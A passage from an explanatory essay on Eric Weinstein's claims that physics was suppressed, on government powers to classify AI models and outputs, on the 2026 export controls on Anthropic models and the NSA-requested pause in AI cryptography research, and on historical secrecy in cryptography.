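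A few minutes earlier he had told a similar story about economics. He and his wife, Pia Malaney, had found a way for economic models to let people's tastes change over time, but two Nobel laureates had assumed in a well-known paper that tastes stay fixed. Weinstein said someone then emailed him to say that intelligence money had helped build the University of Chicago's economics department as a bulwark against communism. According to the email, the founders "forgot to tell our descendants", who went on defending the old assumptions after the Cold War ended. This would explain how a secret policy could hold back a field without any living conspirators, and it is more plausible than a continuous plot. But his evidence is again a remark from someone he doesn't name.

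In August 2025 Weinstein broadened the story further. He asked Grok whether it knew of Andreessen's claim that "entire fields of theoretical physics went into the black" and that somebody had "silently" and deliberately stopped all public progress. He also said he had searched both investors' comments and found no sign that they meant only nuclear physics. The Portal Wiki shows Grok agreeing with him. His point was fair at the time, since "the nuclear era" refers to a period rather than a branch of physics, but six months later Horowitz specified "nuclear physics".

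The White House story would independently support Weinstein's theory if it came from someone with separate knowledge of what the government had hidden. His suspicions about physics predate the story, so he didn't get them from Andreessen. But nobody has shown that the official had seen any secret files on the history of physics, and a White House aide could have learned about wartime secrecy from published books. In June 2025 Weinstein used his theory about physics to explain what Andreessen had heard, and by August he was citing Andreessen's account as support for the same theory. Unless the official or at least one suppressed field is named, the story is an ambiguous second-hand remark.

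### AI as a weapon

By August 2026, Weinstein mainly objected to companies selling AI at all. On the *All-In* podcast, he called it "insane" to offer AI as a commercial product and described AI as a military research project. According to Shortform's summary, he compared it to a physically restrained Hannibal Lecter, the murderous psychiatrist in *The Silence of the Lambs*, and to a portable nuclear weapon on sale in a shop.

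Calling AI a military project is mostly wrong as history. The US Navy paid for some of the earliest work on neural networks in the 1950s, but private companies built the models now on sale. Buchanan told Klein that AI was perhaps the first revolutionary technology in a long time that the government hadn't funded in its early days. Weinstein's description makes more sense as a view of how the government ought to treat AI. On that reading, the Lecter comparison has some merit, because it suggests that a model's safeguards restrain a dangerous ability without removing it. Buchanan similarly said that the safeguards on open-weight models, such as those against helping with a biological weapon, are "pretty easy to remove".

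David Friedberg replied that open-weight models are already out. This is a serious practical objection, because a government can seize a bomb or shut a shop but can't recall a file that people all over the world have copied. Weinstein could consistently accept this point about today's models and still want to keep stronger ones off the market. He would then need to say how dangerous a model has to be before it counts as a weapon. The comparison with a nuclear bomb doesn't help set that threshold, because models also have ordinary uses, such as writing software and tutoring children, and bombs don't.

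Weinstein also predicted on *All-In* that an AI trained, perhaps in China, on the ideas physicists rejected will find the physics that string theory hid. This prediction is separate from the claim that AI is a weapon, and from the White House story, which is about whether a state may classify the mathematics of AI. AI could be as dangerous as Weinstein thinks, or harmless, whether or not a government has the legal power to classify it. The prediction about physics can come true only if there is hidden physics to find. Horowitz also hopes that AI will restart progress in physics, but his hope doesn't require anyone to have hidden anything.

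Weinstein's prediction also fits the version of his history in which string theorists ignored good ideas much better than the one in which the government moved successful research into secret laboratories. Ideas ignored out of pride or self-interest would still be in published papers and drafts, including Geometric Unity, and an AI could read them and work out their consequences. Secret results would not be in the training data, so the AI would have to discover them again. In either case it would need experiments to tell a true theory from one that is merely consistent. China is also an odd place to expect the breakthrough, because Chinese physicists have never been subject to American secrecy law and still have not found the missing physics in the 40 years since string theory became dominant.

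### Open physics, closed AI

Weinstein complains that the government closed off physics because it was dangerous, but he wishes it had held back AI for the same reason. In November 2025 he wrote that physics done well is "very very dangerous after all", and that he wanted to get back to doing it, "Even the kind that goes boom". If danger justifies keeping AI off the market, it seems to justify some secrecy in physics too.

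His remarks in the 2024 discussion offer the best way to reconcile the two. Speaking about dangerous biology, he accepted that the public can't see everything, and gave the weaponisation of anthrax as an example. But he asked that "somebody who holds my general concerns", with the right expertise, take part in the decision. On this reading, he accepts some secrecy but objects to using it to deceive a country's own scientists and shut out its best people. A government that let physicists spend 40 years on a theory it knew to be harmless would fail his test badly. The Manhattan Project would pass fairly well because, although it hid its work from the public, it recruited many of the leading physicists and they made rapid progress. AI developed in a secret but accountable government programme might also pass.

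This makes his position more coherent but doesn't fully resolve the difficulty. He says he wants physics done in the open, including the physics behind bombs, and a secret programme with better oversight would still be closed. He could add that publishing an equation is different from selling a finished product. Turning nuclear physics into a bomb takes scarce material and a large industry, whereas a customer can use an AI model straight away. The distinction is sensible, but it weakens his case for having held AI back at the research stage, before there was anything to sell. It is also hard to reconcile with his prediction that AI will find the hidden physics. If that physics is as dangerous as he fears, and AI shortens the path from an equation to a weapon, publishing the equation also becomes riskier.

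The open sale of AI raises another problem for his account of physics. He suspects the US government of steering a whole science into a dead end because some future discovery might affect weapons, yet the same government let companies sell a technology he considers comparable to a nuclear weapon. He could answer that Washington paid for most physics research and so had some control over it, while AI developed in private firms before officials understood what it could do. That is plausible, but string theorists worked mostly in universities, where they chose their own problems and published the results.

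## Whether governments could classify AI, and what they had done by December 2026

Under existing law, the US government can treat some of what an AI model writes as secret. Zhang and Henderson argue that if a chatbot gave a user workable instructions for a nuclear bomb, the reply might well be Restricted Data, even if the model had pieced it together from public sources. The definition applies whether a person or a machine produced the data. The Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors, could subpoena the developer to examine what the model produces.

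The developer could hardly claim it didn't know about the danger. In the *Progressive* case, Judge Warren more or less inferred "reason to believe" from the danger of the material, and AI companies have published warnings about this danger themselves. A government lawyer could cite Anthropic's statement in October 2024 that it was "substantially closer" to risks involving nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction than it had been a year earlier.

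Zhang and Henderson distinguish closed models from open-weight ones. Customers reach a closed model only through the company's servers, where the company can filter the answers, so probably only the answers would be born secret. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its filters, so its weights (the trained parameters), or the portion of them that holds the nuclear information, might be Restricted Data from the moment training put the information there. No court has tested this reading, and it would be awkward to apply. Separating the secret portion of a file of a trillion numbers would be very hard, so officials might have to treat the whole model as secret or none of it. A strong model might also contain no secret and still work one out from textbook physics when a user asked.

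None of this covers the mathematics of AI, and a model with no nuclear knowledge would fall outside the Act even if it were very good at hacking or biology.

In practice the government and the companies have cooperated. In August 2025 Anthropic described a filter it had developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that maintains American nuclear weapons. The agency's specialists had been testing Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge since 2024. They could not share secrets, so they gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that its staff were allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a separate program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. The filter blocks some answers, but the model stays on sale. In a test on several hundred artificial questions, it caught about 95 percent of the dangerous ones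 and flagged none of the harmless ones. Real users who disguise their purpose would presumably get past it more often.

### The cryptography precedent

The government has tried before to restrict mathematics itself. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, had advanced cryptography largely to itself. Researchers at Stanford and MIT then invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages. In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer, writing as a private citizen, warned the engineers' professional body, the IEEE, that discussing such work at an international conference might break the arms export rules. Martin Hellman of Stanford still discussed the work at a conference that autumn, but on a lawyer's advice he presented his students' papers himself. The next year the Justice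 Department told the White House science adviser that using the export rules to stop private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

The NSA had stronger legal grounds for secrecy when inventors applied for patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret, even one the government had no part in. In 1978 it sent such orders to George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, and to a group in Seattle that had built a voice scrambler. Both complained publicly, and the government lifted the orders within months. The Act remained in force, and more than 5,000 secrecy orders were in effect in the early 2020s. But it mainly affects people who apply for patents, and an AI company can keep a training method as a trade secret instead.

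The NSA also tried voluntary review. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended that authors send papers on cryptography to the agency before publication. Davida, who sat on the panel, dissented. Some authors complied, and the agency seldom objected. In 1989 it objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students, and Merkle's employer, Xerox, agreed not to publish it. Someone passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Voluntary review had worked much better under Gregory Breit's committee in 1940, but the physicists involved were afraid of a German bomb, whereas many cryptographers thought the public needed strong codes.

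Export rules on software lasted longest. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley (not the physicist Jeremy Bernstein), asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed a licence, as if he were exporting arms, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. In 1999 an appeal panel agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place. In April 2000 another appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the licensing rules were valid.

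Restrictions on ideas mostly failed, while restrictions on products had a real effect for some years. American companies shipped browsers abroad with encryption keys of only 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher used borrowed computers to try possible keys and found the right one in eight days.

Commentators disagree about how far the Bernstein case would protect AI. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear. The distinction makes some sense because programmers write source code partly to explain a method to each other, and nobody reads a file of weights for that purpose. Mark and Scher also expect that classifying AI research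 would be a classic prior restraint and that Congress would have to authorize it. They are not hostile to the idea, however, and offer the Atomic Energy Act as an administrative model. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI.

### Review before release, and the June export order

The Trump administration came to office opposed to this kind of oversight and revoked Biden's order on AI safety testing on its first day. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the administration changed course in the spring of 2026 because of Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding ways to break into software that officials considered it a security risk. Google, Microsoft and xAI then promised the government early access to their models.

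On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, it told the security agencies to build a secret test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They were also to design a scheme under which developers could offer unreleased models for review, giving the government access up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as quoted in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. On paper, it therefore restricted no ideas and could delay a product only if the developer agreed. The order invoked no statute that could have supported a licence requirement, and an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly have blocked one.

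Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private, legally binding letter that required it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were American. Anthropic said officials were worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards. The company considered these bypasses minor and common to other models.

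Letters of this kind are routine in the chip trade. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* traces the power to issue them to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and finds only the breadth of this order unprecedented. Still, the order's legal basis was weak, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. One of the rules Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, including Russia and China, rather than foreigners in general.

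The larger difficulty is the deemed export rule. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a French colleague, the law treats it as an export to France. But the rule requires a "release" of technology or source code, and someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce said in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release, and it had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

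Commerce could point to distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training a rival on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, selling answers begins to look like releasing it. The Harvard essay responds by comparing the answers to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can laboriously work back from object code to the source code, yet the rules expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. That argument seems persuasive for ordinary customers, but it doesn't help Anthropic's foreign engineers who handle the weights directly. For them, the order was probably lawful if the models were controllable at all.

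A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes a June 30 letter in which Commerce wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence. The models returned on July 1. The order had restricted access to a product, but anyone could still publish or discuss how such models work.

The pressure also affected OpenAI. On June 26 the company confirmed that it would release its GPT-5.6 models first to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). No public order required this, but a competitor had just lost its two best products overnight.

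In early August the administration reportedly finished the review scheme and kept the text secret. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, calls the scheme voluntary "in name only". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also describes it as licensing in practice and points out that outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether a company in the scheme could still share a model with a foreign government. The scheme makes Weinstein's suspicions harder to dismiss in one respect, because officials were running an important control on technology without publishing its terms. But secret rules for releasing a product are very different from secret science, and outsiders learned of the scheme within weeks.

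### The pause in cryptography research

The government came closer to restricting ideas in the autumn, again in cryptography. In July Anthropic had published two attacks found with Mythos. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and a better attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

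On December 2, the NSA and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The next day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the NSA's request. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google had also paused and that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, carried by Geo News, 2026). In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) was less sure that every company had complied, and reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models.

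The companies' joint statement of December 5, published by Anthropic (2026), does not mention a pause, but nothing in it rules one out. The companies confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet encryption, and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also defended the research, arguing that slowing it would not stop adversaries from finding the same things.

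This is the closest case on record to what Andreessen says a Biden official threatened, and it happened under the president Andreessen had endorsed. Sam Altman of OpenAI defended the government's role on the podcast of Andreessen's firm, calling encryption "a little bit of special case". It is one, because the request covered only code-breaking and not the rest of mathematics or AI.

Nobody has identified a legal power behind the request. Ordinary classification would not have been enough, because the 2009 executive order that governs it applies only to information the government owns, produces or controls, and two companies' private discoveries do not obviously qualify. Reuters reported that the NSA was considering firmer rules: security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptography, a first look at important findings, and limits on what customers can do with commercial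 models. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. One of its sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work.

### Plutonium, chips and weights

Secrecy has never been the only barrier to building a nuclear weapon. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or a few tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and making either takes a large plant that satellites and inspectors can find. If John Aristotle Phillips was right that the design is the easy part, the scarcity of the material has done more than secrecy to keep the number of nuclear states small.

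Advanced chips limit who can make a frontier AI model, much as enrichment plants limit who can make a bomb. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, a handful of companies can make them, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. Chips are less like the uranium itself, because each new bomb needs more fissile material, whereas a finished model can be copied at almost no cost. A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Chips also limit how many copies someone can run at once, but a thief who has a model's weights can run it on a small fraction of the chips used to train it.

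Control over the copying of open-weight models has already been lost. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export rules can still work at certain bottlenecks, but not on the published weights. According to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the administration's review scheme apparently excludes such models, including the capable Chinese ones that many American startups use. The basic methods are public too. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and no government can make it secret now.

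Classification is more likely to work for methods that a few companies have never published. Relatively few people know them, the companies already guard them for commercial reasons, and an outsider who learned one would still need chips to use it. The government could also avoid much of the constitutional problem by working through contracts. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a secrecy agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without clearing it first. Engineers who accepted clearances as a condition of their work would be in a similar position, and the government would not need an injunction against a publisher who had never agreed to secrecy.

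Such secrecy has worked before for pure mathematics at a private company. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard. Its team discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to break ciphers by comparing how they encrypt pairs of similar messages, and strengthened the design against it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the technique secret. The Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990, and IBM's Don Coppersmith did not confirm until 1994 that the company had known about it for some 20 years.

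Other secrets lasted only a few years. Clifford Cocks, at the British signals agency GCHQ, worked out the main method of public-key encryption in 1973, and the MIT team found it independently in 1977. The discoveries of 2026 look more like that case, since two companies found weaknesses separately within months. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the work that Americans could not. One of the Reuters sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind, and the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months.

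Even a short delay could help if defenders used it. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027. Once everyone else has moved too, an attack on the old encryption loses much of its value, although a spy who has stored old messages could still read them. No similar switch would make a secret training method less valuable, so a government that classified one would have to keep it from rivals for as long as it gave an advantage. Many of the engineers who understood it would be foreign nationals who could go home.
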